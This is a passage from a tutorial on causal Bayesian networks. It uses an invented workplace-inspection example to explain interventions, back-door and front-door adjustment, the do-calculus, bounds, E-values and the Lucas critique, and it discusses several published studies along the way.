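| Present practice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 44% | 15.9% |
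| Inspect all high-risk sites and no others | 1 | 0 | 40% | 15.5% |
| Inspect every site | 1 | 1 | 100% | 14.3% |

A visit lowers the chance of an accident by 8 points at a high-risk site (from 34% to 26%) and by 2 points at a low-risk one (from 8.5% to 6.5%). High-risk sites are 40% of the total. If h and l are the two chances of a visit, the accident rate in per cent is therefore

18.7 − 3.2h − 1.2l

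The lottery and the high-risk rule each use 4,000 visits. Compared with no inspections, the rule prevents 320 accidents and the lottery 176. Present practice does slightly worse than the rule despite using 400 more visits, because inspectors make 1,200 visits to low-risk sites and miss 800 high-risk ones.

The lottery would, however, let the ministry check the forecast of a 4.4-point difference. It would give visited and unvisited sites the same mix of risk, so the ministry could compare their accident rates directly.

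A policy can also change only part of a table. If the ministry orders visits to all high-risk sites but leaves inspectors free to choose among the others, the high-risk row becomes 1 and the low-risk row stays at 0.2. Inspectors would then visit 52% of sites, and the accident rate would be 15.3%. Pearl used this construction for actions that take effect only when a precondition holds and otherwise leave the usual mechanism in place.

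### Several actions, together or in sequence

Suppose the ministry could also make safety measures compulsory, and every site complied. Setting S to 1 everywhere gives an accident rate of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 11.0%. That is 4.9 points below the present rate, while visiting every site would lower it by 1.6 points. Doing both would still give a rate of 11.0%, rather than lowering it by the combined 6.5 points, because in this graph visits affect accidents only through safety measures, which every site would already have.

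Pearl pointed out that if all we have is one probability distribution for action A and another for action B, we cannot deduce what would happen if we took both actions. We would have to specify a distribution for every combination of actions in advance. With a causal Bayesian network, we can calculate the combined effect by replacing the table that each action changes.

A later decision often depends on how an earlier one turned out, as when a doctor chooses the next treatment after seeing how the patient responded to the last. Tian's formula also covers such plans, provided that the variables are indexed by time and each decision uses only what is known when it is made.

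To extend the example, suppose inspectors visit all high-risk sites in spring and return in late summer to those that still have no measures. Suppose also that half of the sites that receive a return visit then adopt measures before the autumn, and that no site drops the measures it has. With subscripts for the two rounds, the formula is

P(R) × P\*(I₁ | R) × P(S₁ | I₁) × P\*(I₂ | R, S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁, I₂) × P(A | R, S₂)

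The ministry supplies the two starred tables. Of the 4,000 high-risk sites, 2,800 adopt measures after the first visit and 1,200 do not. After return visits to those 1,200, another 600 adopt them. The 3,400 high-risk sites with measures have 680 accidents, and the 600 without have 240. The 6,000 low-risk sites receive no visits and have 510 accidents. The total is 1,430 accidents, the same as for visiting every site once, but with 5,200 visits instead of 10,000.

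What inspectors find in summer depends on what they did in spring. The calculation therefore has to weight each intermediate result by how often it would occur under the plan, as does the formula for such strategies in *Identifying Optimal Sequential Decisions* (2012). In the present records, 38% of high-risk sites have no measures. Under the plan, only 30% would lack them by summer, because inspectors would already have visited every high-risk site.

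A return visit lowers a site's chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. Under this plan, however, high-risk sites with a return visit would have an accident rate of 30%, against 20% for those that needed only one visit, because inspectors return only to the sites that did not respond the first time. Simply comparing the two rates would again give a misleading picture of what the visits do.

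### From forecasts to a choice

The network forecasts what each policy would do, but choosing between policies also requires values. Suppose a visit costs the ministry £1,000 and an accident costs society £30,000. For 10,000 sites the yearly totals are:

| Policy | Visits | Accidents | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect no site | 0 | 1,870 | £56.1 million |
| Lottery over 40% of sites | 4,000 | 1,694 | £54.8 million |
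| Inspect every site | 10,000 | 1,430 | £52.9 million |
| Present practice | 4,400 | 1,590 | £52.1 million |
| Inspect all high-risk sites and no others | 4,000 | 1,550 | £50.5 million |
| The same, with return visits | 5,200 | 1,430 | £48.1 million |

Inspecting every site prevents more accidents than inspecting only the high-risk ones, but costs more overall. A visit to a low-risk site prevents 0.02 accidents on average, worth £600, which is less than the visit costs. At a high-risk site, a visit prevents 0.08, worth £2,400.

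The ministry doesn't need to know the exact cost of an accident to choose among the policies without return visits. By these figures, a single visit to a high-risk site is worthwhile if an accident costs more than 12.5 times as much as the visit, and a single visit to a low-risk site is worthwhile if an accident costs more than 50 times as much. Between those limits, the best of these policies is to visit only the high-risk sites.

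An analyst can assign a cost to any variable in the network. A visit raises the chance that a site adopts measures from 30% to 70%, and the firm pays for those measures. If measures cost more than £3,500 per site, even a single visit to a high-risk site costs more than it saves.

For a sequence of decisions, we start with the last one. A return visit to a high-risk site without measures saves £3,000 on average, while one to a low-risk site would save £750, so only the high-risk sites should get return visits. We can then compare the options for spring. Working backwards saves us from listing every possible plan, whose number grows very quickly with the number of decisions.

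Decision analysts often draw such problems as influence diagrams, in which each decision has its own variable and the analyst specifies how it affects the others. Pearl objected that this requires the analyst to anticipate every action. An engineer looking for a fault in a circuit would not want to add a variable for replacing each component, because the circuit diagram already shows what a replacement would do. Similarly, a causal Bayesian network can forecast the effects of policies that its builders did not anticipate.

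### Larger networks

With four variables we could list every combination, but for large networks software needs a more efficient way to calculate the sum. Exact methods avoid the full list by summing over one variable at a time. In the example, under a policy of visiting every site, we can first average over measures, which gives accident rates of 26% and 6.5% for the two kinds of site. We then average over risk to get an overall rate of 14.3%.

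How well this works depends on the graph. In a long chain of variables the intermediate tables stay tiny, but in a densely connected graph they may have millions of entries. Fixing a variable often makes the calculation easier because it removes arrows. Once the analyst has redrawn the graph, the software can also ignore any variable with no route along the arrows to the outcome. Otherwise the calculation is the same as for an ordinary Bayesian network, so the same programs can do it.

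When exact methods are too slow, analysts simulate. They follow the arrows, drawing a value for each variable after its parents have values. For a policy of visiting every site, the program makes a site high-risk with probability 0.4, sets I to 1, sets S to 1 with probability 0.7, and then draws A using the table row that matches the site's risk and measures. The share of simulated sites with an accident estimates the accident rate under that policy.

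Simulation also shows the difference between seeing and doing. To learn about the sites that inspectors visit now, we would generate sites from the original tables and discard those without a visit. Most of the remaining sites would be foundries. To learn about the policy, we change how the program generates I and keep every site. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) likewise describes observation as filtering samples and intervention as changing the mechanism that produces them.

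With 10,000 simulated sites, the typical error in an accident rate near 15% is about 0.4 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between present practice and the high-risk rule. With a million sites, the error falls to about 0.04 points. Simulating more sites does not correct errors in the tables or the graph.

### Transport forecasts from a learned graph

Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, applied this kind of simulation to how people travel. Transport planners usually forecast with a logit model, which scores each mode of transport from its time, its cost and the traveller's characteristics, and turns the scores into probabilities. They simulate a change in one characteristic by holding the others fixed. For example, if they simulate older people giving up their driving licences, those people still have their cars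 in the model.

Yun and colleagues instead learned a graph over the characteristics from data, after ruling out some arrows, such as any into gender. They kept the choice of transport outside the graph and calculated it from scores, as in a logit model. To allow for uncertainty about the graph, they fitted ten versions of the whole model and averaged the forecasts.

They used two datasets. In one, 863 commuters in Seoul each made six hypothetical choices between bus, subway and on-demand transit. The other covered 81,086 real trips in London on foot, by bicycle, by public transport or by car.

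To simulate a change, they set a characteristic to its new value, cut the arrows into it and updated everything downstream in arrow order. They drew yes-or-no characteristics at random from their new probabilities and averaged over many draws. For continuous characteristics, such as the length of a trip, they kept each traveller's deviation from the model's prediction and moved only the prediction. Finally they recalculated the choice of transport. They averaged each result over the trips or choices that the simulation covered, which in the first example below are only those of licence holders aged 50 or over. Some of the changes, in percentage points, were:

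| Simulated change | Mode | Model with a graph | Standard logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul: licence holders aged 50 or over give up their licences | on-demand transit | −0.99 | −0.64 |
| | bus | +0.47 | +0.87 |
| | subway | +0.53 | −0.23 |
| London: travellers are ten years older | driving | +2.69 | +0.43 |
| | public transport | −1.87 | −0.11 |
| London: public transport is free | driving | −0.93 | −0.16 |
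| | public transport | +1.84 | +0.70 |

In the Seoul simulation, giving up a licence also made people much less likely to own a car, and the predicted effect on subway use changed sign. In London, ageing by ten years raised the chance of having a licence and a car and lowered the chance of commuting, so the simulated shift towards driving was several times as large.

The graph does not account for every difference between the models. Their forecasts for free public transport also differ, even though fares are not in the graph. Yun and colleagues attribute that gap to their more flexible way of scoring the travel modes. The same flexibility may explain part of the gap in the other simulations, but the comparison with the standard model does not separate its effect from the graph's.

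The new model predicted 58.4% of choices correctly in Seoul and 74.2% in London, against 58.3% and 74.0% for the standard one, so predictive accuracy doesn't settle which forecasts to believe either. The forecasts depend heavily on particular arrows in the graphs. The Seoul result relies on an arrow from licence to car, but some people get a licence because they want to own a car. To the extent that the arrow should point the other way, taking away licences would not reduce car ownership. The London graph has an arrow from holding a licence to having an age-based fare concession. Yun and colleagues warn against reading this arrow as a rule about who qualifies, but the simulation has to treat it as causal.

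The study also assumes causal sufficiency. It proposes comparing the simulated changes with real ones, using data collected from the same people over time. Until someone makes that comparison, the study provides stronger evidence that the choice of graph affects a forecast than that these forecasts are accurate.

### Questions about a particular case

Yun and colleagues kept each traveller's deviation from the prediction. Doing so requires an equation for the individual, which a table of probabilities doesn't provide, and an assumption that whatever made the traveller unusual would stay the same after the change. The inspectorate faces the same problem when it asks about a particular accident.

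The tables give forecasts for any group that the ministry can pick out before acting, such as high-risk sites. But they are not enough when we know what happened without an action and ask what would have happened with it, for example whether measures would have prevented an accident at a high-risk site that had no measures.

The tables are consistent with measures preventing half of the accidents at such sites and causing none, and equally consistent with measures preventing all of them and causing new ones elsewhere. The probability that measures would have prevented this accident could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

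Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, studied formulas of this kind, which combine what happened with what would have happened under an intervention. They report that a method Pearl gave in 2000 is wrong for causal Bayesian networks, as Sander Beckers had shown, although Pearl wrote that it worked for them. In this method, the analyst uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the variables without parents, then makes the intervention, and then calculates the outcome from the altered network. The method works in models that use deterministic equations, where all the randomness is in the variables without parents.

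The error appears even without an intervention. The probability that the high-risk site had an accident, given that it did, must be 100%. But the method returns 27.6%, the ordinary accident rate for high-risk sites under present practice, because risk is the only variable in the inspection graph without parents and we already know that it is high. The accident also carried information about chance events at the site, but the method discards this information because no variable without parents represents those events. Galhotra and Halpern use an equally simple counterexample, in which the method gives a probability of one half to something already known to be true.

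Their own solution treats every row of every table as a separate random draw. For each site, we imagine drawing in advance whether it would have an accident with measures and whether it would have one without, and we do the same for the other rows. The inspection network has nine rows, each with two possible results, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each combination determines what would happen under any intervention. If the draws are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination, then add up the probabilities of the combinations in which the formula is true.

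Galhotra and Halpern proved that this gives a single answer to every such formula. Many common questions have a shortcut. The probability that measures would have prevented the accident at the high-risk site is the probability that a high-risk site with measures has no accident, which is 80%. If we did not know the site's risk, we would average over it. The records contain 980 accidents at sites without measures, 608 at high-risk sites and 372 at low-risk ones, so the answer would be (608 × 0.80 + 372 × 0.95) / 980, or about 86%.

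The calculation depends on rows within the same table being independent, which is a stronger assumption than modularity. Galhotra and Halpern consider it reasonable when analysts can observe all the parents of a variable, so that nothing else influences it. Their examples are software faults, where engineers can see the code and its settings, and factories with sensors at each stage.

The assumption is hard to defend for workplace accidents. A worn floor or a tired worker makes an accident more likely both with and without measures, so the two draws should be related. Independence would also mean that measures would cause an accident at 12 of every 100 high-risk sites. If measures never cause accidents, the right answer for the high-risk site is 50%, not 80%. We cannot tell from the records which figure is right, and the choice could reverse the verdict in a compensation claim if the court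 asks whether measures would more likely than not have prevented the accident.

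## When a common cause was not recorded

The forecasts of 14.3% with every site inspected and 18.7% with none relied on records of each site's risk. Suppose now that nobody recorded it. Risk still attracts inspectors and still causes accidents, but the ministry has only these figures for the same 10,000 sites:

| Inspected | Measures | Sites | Accidents | Accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
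| yes | yes | 3,080 | 490 | 15.9% |
| yes | no | 1,320 | 420 | 31.8% |
| no | yes | 1,680 | 120 | 7.1% |
| no | no | 3,920 | 560 | 14.3% |

The truncated factorisation needs the tables for P(R) and P(A | R, S), but these records can supply neither because they lack data on R. The graph still includes R, so it still satisfies causal sufficiency.

### Identifiable effects

An effect is identifiable if the graph and the observational distribution of the recorded variables together determine it. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, required this to hold for every positive distribution that fits the graph, where "positive" means that every combination of recorded values sometimes occurs. Bareinboim and colleagues stated the same condition in terms of pairs of models. Any two models that share the graph and the observational distribution must also agree on the effect. We can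 therefore prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two such models that disagree on it.

The definition assumes nothing about the numbers in the tables. It also assumes an unlimited sample, so if an effect is not identifiable, collecting more records of the same kind will not make it identifiable.

The truncated factorisation makes every effect identifiable when the inspectorate records every variable. If a variable is unrecorded, whether an effect is identifiable depends on where that variable sits in the graph. Analysts often leave an unrecorded common cause out of the drawing and join the two variables it affects with a dashed, two-headed arrow. The inspection graph then becomes I → S → A, with a dashed arrow between I and A.

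### Back-door adjustment

A back-door path from X to Y is a path that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Such paths can make X and Y vary together even if X has no effect on Y. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains nothing downstream of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. In that case

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

To apply the formula, we compare cases with the same value of Z, then average the results, weighting each value by its share of the whole population. The only back-door path from inspection to accidents is I ← R → A, and when risk is recorded, we can block it by adjusting for R. The formula then gives 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.065 × 0.6 = 14.3%, as before.

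We can sometimes adjust for another variable instead of the common cause. Suppose inspectors chose sites only from a register of hazardous materials, H, so that the path was I ← H ← R → A. Recording H would then be enough, even if the risk, R, were unknown. Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that analysts can use the graph to look for the set of adjustment variables cheapest to measure.

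He also warns against adjusting for as many variables as possible. Suppose the inspectorate counts workers' complaints in the previous year. Strong unions lead to complaints and also persuade inspectors to visit, while old machinery leads to complaints and also causes accidents. Complaints are a collider between unions and machinery, so they block this path between visits and accidents unless we adjust for them. Adjusting opens the path and creates a bias, even though the complaints came before the visits.

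Adjusting for something downstream of the visit causes a different problem because it can hide the visit's effect. Among high-risk sites with measures, 20% have an accident whether or not inspectors came, so an analyst who held risk and measures fixed would conclude that visits have no effect.

The back-door criterion misses some adjustment sets that would also give the right answer. According to *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), Shpitser later found the exact condition under which this kind of adjustment works. That condition does not help here because the ministry can adjust only for S, which is downstream of I.

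### Front-door adjustment

The ministry can still work out the effect of visits on accidents, because visits affect accidents only through measures, which it has records of. It first finds the effect of visits on measures, then the effect of measures on accidents, and combines the two.

The only back-door path from I to S runs through R and A, and the collider A blocks it. The recorded difference in adoption rates, 70% with a visit and 30% without, is therefore the effect of a visit on measures.

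Measures and accidents do have an open back-door path, S ← I ← R → A. Although R is unrecorded, I is also on this path, and adjusting for I blocks it. Inspectors visited 44% of sites, so the accident rates with measures imposed everywhere and forbidden everywhere are

- with measures: 0.44 × 0.159 + 0.56 × 0.071 = 11.0%
- without measures: 0.44 × 0.318 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 22.0%

If inspectors visit every site, 70% of sites will have the first rate and 30% the second. If they visit none, the shares are reversed:

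- every site inspected: 0.7 × 0.110 + 0.3 × 0.220 = 14.3%
- no site inspected: 0.3 × 0.110 + 0.7 × 0.220 = 18.7%

These are the same forecasts as before, from records that never mention risk. (It is a coincidence that 14.3% also appears in the last row of the table above.)

Pearl's front-door criterion states when this works. For a set Z between X and Y, every route along the arrows from X to Y must pass through Z, no back-door path from X to Z may be open, and X must block every back-door path from Z to Y. The formula is

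P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

Here x′ runs over all the values of X, because the inner sum is a back-door adjustment for X. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes the front-door method as applying the back-door criterion twice in a row.

Pearl illustrated the front-door formula with smoking. Some people had suggested that an unobserved genotype causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, in which case comparing smokers with non-smokers would mislead. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and we can measure the tar, the formula gives the effect of smoking on cancer even if such a genotype exists.

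The method also needs data on every combination of X and Z. For a treatment that people either receive or do not, *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) states that there must be both treated and untreated cases at each value of the intermediate variable. If every inspected site had adopted measures, the ministry would have no accident rate for inspected sites without them and could not complete the calculation.

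The same work reports that researchers have rarely applied the front-door criterion, and almost never in the social sciences, probably because its conditions are hard to meet. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes one exception, a stroke study that used the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the intermediate variable.

The inspection example shows why the conditions are demanding. An unrecorded common cause of measures and accidents, such as a conscientious manager, would open a back-door path from S to A that I does not block. An arrow R → S would also open such a path, and it would give visits and measures an unrecorded common cause.

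Without R, the ministry can also no longer check the graph, because both of the independences it could test earlier involve risk. The graph places no restriction on the distribution of I, S and A alone, so any records of these three variables would fit it. *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge* (2023) makes the related point that analysts need to know the graph before they can pick a set that satisfies the criterion.

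### The rules of the do-calculus

The back-door and front-door criteria cover two common patterns. For other graphs, Pearl devised the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do( ). If an analyst can use these rules to remove every do( ), they can calculate the resulting expression from the records.

We check each rule's condition by deleting some arrows from the graph and then testing for d-separation. X, Y, Z and W are non-overlapping sets of variables, and X or W may be empty.

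**Rule 1** lets us add or drop an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are independent given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X. Once we have set X, we can ignore an observation that gives no further information about Y. If the ministry orders a visit, learning the site's risk does not change the probability that the site adopts measures.

**Rule 2** allows an action to be exchanged for an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), do(z), w) if Y and Z are independent given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes Z's effects, so any remaining association between Z and Y must come through a back-door path. If none remains, setting Z and observing Z give the same prediction. For example, ordered and routine visits both give a 70% chance of measures.

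**Rule 3** lets us add or drop an action that has no effect on Y. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are independent given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X and into Z. (We keep the arrows into any member of Z that still has a member of W downstream once the arrows into X are gone.) For example, 40% of sites are high-risk whether or not we order visits.

With these rules we can derive the front-door formula for the inspectorate, following the steps Pearl used for smoking. By ordinary probability, P(A | do(I)) is the sum over S of P(A | do(I), S) × P(S | do(I)). We then remove each do( ) in turn:

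| Step | Rule | Why the graph allows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(S \| do(I)) = P(S \| I) | 2 | The collider A blocks the only back-door path from I to S |
| P(A \| do(I), S) = P(A \| do(I), do(S)) | 2 | With I set from outside, no back-door path from S to A is open |
| P(A \| do(I), do(S)) = P(A \| do(S)) | 3 | I affects A only through S, which we have already set |
| P(I \| do(S)) = P(I) | 3 | Measures do not affect which sites inspectors visit |
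| P(A \| do(S), I) = P(A \| S, I) | 2 | I blocks the back-door path from S to A |

The last two steps turn P(A | do(S)) into the sum over I of P(A | S, I) × P(I), the adjustment that gave 11.0% and 22.0%. The second step adds a do( ) instead of removing one, which makes such derivations hard to find by trial and error.

*Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of energy-efficiency measures, used the do-calculus because some confounders could not be measured. The calculus showed whether the effect was identifiable and gave a formula for it in terms of recorded quantities.

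### What completeness guarantees

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), first published by Huang and Valtorta in 2006, proved that they are. Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently that same year. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) extended the result to effects within a group defined by an observation, such as P(y | do(x), z).

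Pearl (2012) explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that, by this theorem, an effect is not identifiable if no sequence of the rules removes every do( ). Algorithms can determine whether an effect is identifiable in any graph, so an analyst who learns that it is not can stop looking for a formula. The ministry would then have to record another variable, run an experiment or make a further assumption. The theorem does not show whether the graph is right.

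The guarantee also assumes that the analyst has the joint distribution of all the recorded variables. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail when the data come in separate files. In the paper's example, an unrecorded variable affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T. One file has X and Z, another has X and T, and a third has Z and W. The joint distribution of W and T is identifiable from these files, but no sequence of do-calculus rules derives it.

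To calculate the effect, an analyst must solve a set of linear equations for the probability of W given X. The equations may have infinitely many solutions, but all the solutions give the same joint distribution of W and T. Kivva and colleagues proved that no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division works for every model of this kind. The rules can produce only such formulas, so when an analyst combines separate datasets, a failed derivation does not prove that the effect cannot be calculated.

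### An arrow from inspection to accidents

The third step of the derivation works only if there is no arrow I → A. If visits also affect accidents directly, for example because workers take more care afterwards, setting S does not stop I from affecting A. Rule 3 no longer applies, and no other sequence of steps can replace it.

Two models show this. Both have the arrow I → A and an unrecorded R that may affect I and A, and both reproduce the table at the start of this section exactly. In model 1, risk has the same effects as in the original example, and the direct effect of a visit is zero. In model 2, risk has no effect, and a visit multiplies the accident rate by 2.2 at sites with the same measures, perhaps because it disrupts work.

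| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident rate if every site is inspected | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Accident rate if no site is inspected | 18.7% | 12.1% |
| Effect of inspecting every site instead of none | −4.4 points | +8.5 points |

Under Model 2, the official's raw comparison gives the causal effect. We may find this model implausible, but the records cannot rule it out, and the graph no longer does.

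Pearl uses the term "bow" for an arrow from X to another variable when the two also have an unrecorded common cause. If the other variable is the outcome or lies on a causal path to it, the effect of X on the outcome is not identifiable. In the original graph, the only arrow out of I goes to S, and I and S have no unrecorded common cause. Adding I → A creates a bow because I and A do have one.

Some forecasts remain valid despite the extra arrow. Adjusting for I still blocks every back-door path from S to A, so the ministry can predict that making measures compulsory would result in an accident rate of 11.0%.

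The front-door calculation still gives the effect that comes through measures, even when there is also a direct effect. If a lottery gave measures to 70% of sites while inspectors went on choosing sites as they do now, the accident rate would be 14.3%, compared with 18.7% if it gave them to 30%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is the benefit that comes through measures alone. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* cites work in which the formula likewise gives an indirect effect when a direct one exists, though under different assumptions.

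### Bounds from the records alone

Even when an effect is not identifiable, the records put bounds on it. As we saw, inspecting every site must give an accident rate of at least 9.1%, because nothing changes at the sites that inspectors already visit, which have 910 accidents. Nobody has seen what happens after a visit to the other 5,600 sites. If all of them had an accident, the total would be 910 + 5,600 = 6,510, so the rate lies between 9.1% and 65.1%.

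If inspectors visited no sites, the 5,600 sites that were not visited would still have 680 accidents, and the other 4,400 could have anywhere from 0 to 4,400. The accident rate would then be between 6.8% and 50.8%.

The effect of inspecting every site is the difference between the two rates. It is lowest when the first rate is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, and highest in the opposite case:

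- lowest: 9.1 − 50.8 = −41.7 points
- highest: 65.1 − 6.8 = +58.3 points

An unrecorded cause could be strong enough to produce either extreme of the range, so reanalyzing the same records cannot narrow it without a further assumption. For a yes-or-no policy and outcome, the range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show whether the policy helps or harms.

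The same reasoning works for ratios. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) presents bounds by Sjölander that use only the observed data. For the inspectorate, these bounds imply that inspecting every site would multiply the accident rate by between 0.18 and 9.6.

The range narrows if the ministry is willing to assume that a visit never causes an accident. Inspecting the 5,600 unvisited sites would then leave them with at most their present 680 accidents. With every site inspected, the accident rate would be between 9.1% and 15.9%, and the effect would be between −41.7 points and zero.

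Assigning visits by lottery would help more, because the effect is identifiable if inspectors follow the draw. If they sometimes ignore it, an unrecorded reason for doing so may also affect accidents. Pearl shows that the effect is then again not identifiable in general, though analysts can use the lottery to calculate upper and lower bounds, and for some distributions the two bounds are equal. Assuming a linear relationship would also make the effect identifiable, if the ministry could defend that assumption.

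### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis is a middle option between reporting a single figure and a range of 100 points. It calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn a result. A common measure is the E-value, which comes from a bound that Ding and VanderWeele proved in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015).

The bound uses two numbers. For the inspectorate, RR_EU is the largest factor by which any value of the confounder is more common among inspected sites than among the others. RR_UD is the largest factor by which the confounder changes the accident rate among sites with the same inspection status. Together they give the bounding factor

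B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

If the observed risk ratio is above 1, the true ratio is at least the observed one divided by B. In one of the paper's examples, the observed ratio is 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.1. A confounder with both strengths equal to 2 has B = 1.33, so it could lower the ratio no further than 1.58, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.33.

For the E-value we assume that the two strengths are equal and ask how large they must be for B to match the observed ratio RR. Solving g² / (2g − 1) = RR for g gives

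E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The official found accident rates of 20.7% and 12.1%, a ratio of 1.70. The E-value is 1.70 + √(1.70 × 0.70) = 2.8. To explain away the whole association, an unrecorded confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 2.8 with both the exposure and accidents, or a higher ratio with one if its ratio with the other were lower.

In the invented example, we know the confounder was site risk. High-risk sites make up 72.7% of inspected sites and 14.3% of the rest, so RR_EU is 5.1. High-risk sites have four times as many accidents as low-risk sites with the same inspection status, so RR_UD is 4. B is therefore 2.5, and the true ratio could be as low as 1.70 / 2.5 = 0.68. It is actually 14.3 / 18.7 = 0.76, so accounting for risk reverses the official's finding.

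The ministry could also calculate an E-value for a forecast that already adjusts for risk. Ratios below 1 are inverted first, so 0.76 becomes about 1.31, which gives an E-value of 1.9. Another unrecorded cause, such as tip-offs about dangerous managers, could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit of visits if, after allowing for risk, it had risk ratios of about 1.9 with both the visits and the outcome, which is not a very strong association. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) lists E-values of 1.43 for a ratio of 1.1 and 3.41 for a ratio of 2, so modest effects are easier to explain away than large ones.

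Somebody still has to judge whether a confounder strong enough to explain the association is likely. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) treats the result as open to doubt if a confounder of the required strength is probable. In *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026), confounding by smoking at an assumed strength could not remove an association with an observed ratio of 3.9, but that conclusion depends on whether the assumed strength is right. The phrase "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title refers to the form of the confounder.

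### A test that needs a trial

An analyst cannot tell from observational data alone whether an adjustment has dealt with every confounder. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, proposed a statistical test that also uses a randomised trial of the same treatment. The analyst estimates the effect from the trial and again from the observational data, adjusting the second estimate for the recorded variables, then tests whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. To measure how much the difference varies by chance, the analyst resamples each dataset many times and recalculates it.

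Suppose the ministry inspects a randomly chosen half of 1,000 sites and finds that visits lower the accident rate by 4.4 points. The raw comparison in its records shows a rise of 8.5 points. The two results differ by 12.9 points and the typical error in the trial's estimate is about 2.3 points, so the test would almost certainly reject the raw comparison. But a trial of this size would usually fail to detect a remaining bias of 2 points.

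In simulations with 100 people in the trial and 2,000 in the observational data, Liu and Xie's test wrongly detected confounding in 5.0% to 5.3% of datasets that had none, close to the intended 5%. For a linear model, they also worked out the test's power, which is its chance of detecting confounding that exists. Power rises with the size of the trial and with the strength of the link between the treatment and the confounder.

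More surprisingly, they report that power does not depend on how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. Their theorem assumes that the confounder's effect stays in fixed proportion to the recorded variable's effect and to the noise, so all three grow together. The result requires such a condition because a confounder with no effect on the outcome produces no bias to detect.

They also tried the test on data from the STAR project, a trial in Tennessee in the 1980s that assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They kept 200 pupils as the trial and built a biased "observational" dataset from the rest. In urban and suburban schools they dropped the lower-scoring half of pupils in small classes, and in rural and inner-city schools the higher-scoring half of pupils in regular classes. The estimated gains in test scores from small classes were:

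| | Trial | Observational data | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School location included | 25.38 | 29.64 | no |
| School location left out | 24.65 | 41.39 | yes |

Liu and Xie take this as evidence that the test detects a hidden confounder. However, they selected pupils by their scores within each kind of school, and comparing pupils at schools in similar locations should not fully remove the resulting bias. The first row is therefore a doubtful example of data without confounding.

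The test also assumes that the trial and the observational data cover the same range of cases and that the treatment has the same effect in both. A non-significant result may only mean that the trial was too small, or that biases in different groups cancelled out in the average. Liu and Xie acknowledge that a significant result may have causes other than a hidden confounder, such as adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects. If inspectors took more care over visits in the trial than in ordinary practice, the two estimates would differ even if every common cause had been recorded, and the ministry might wrongly blame confounding.

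## Whether the policy leaves the rest of the system unchanged

The forecast for inspecting every site assumes that 70% of visited sites would still adopt measures, even if the same inspectors had to make 10,000 visits a year instead of 4,400. Suppose that the visits become so hurried that only 50% do. The accident rate is 11.0% if every site has measures and 22.0% if none does, so it would now be

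0.5 × 11.0% + 0.5 × 22.0% = 16.5%

This is worse than the present 15.9%, even though the ministry has more than doubled the number of visits. If each visit costs £1,000 and each accident costs £30,000, the total cost is £59.5 million, which is more than the £56.1 million it would cost if the ministry inspected nobody.

If a share q of visited sites adopts measures, the accident rate is (22 − 11q)%, which equals 15.9% when q is about 0.55. The ministry therefore only needs to predict whether q would stay above 0.55. Visiting only the high-risk sites takes 4,000 visits, fewer than now, so the forecast for that rule wouldn't be wrong because of hurried visits.

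The forecast of 14.3% fails because the policy changes the table for S, violating the modularity assumption. The example has no hidden confounder, and the tables describe the present correctly.

### When people learn the rule

Managers may also respond to the inspection rule. Some unvisited sites may adopt measures because an inspector might come. If the ministry announces that it will visit only high-risk sites, managers of low-risk sites will know that no inspector is coming, and fewer of them may adopt measures. The 15.5% forecast for this rule assumes that 30% of low-risk sites would still do so. If fewer than about 17% did, the rule would lead to more accidents than present practice.

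Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large economic models of the time had equations for how much households consume, how much firms invest and so on, with coefficients estimated from past data. To assess a policy, economists changed the policy variables and kept the coefficients the same. Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decisions, and that the best decision depends on what people expect to happen. A new policy changes their expectations, so they decide differently and the coefficients change.

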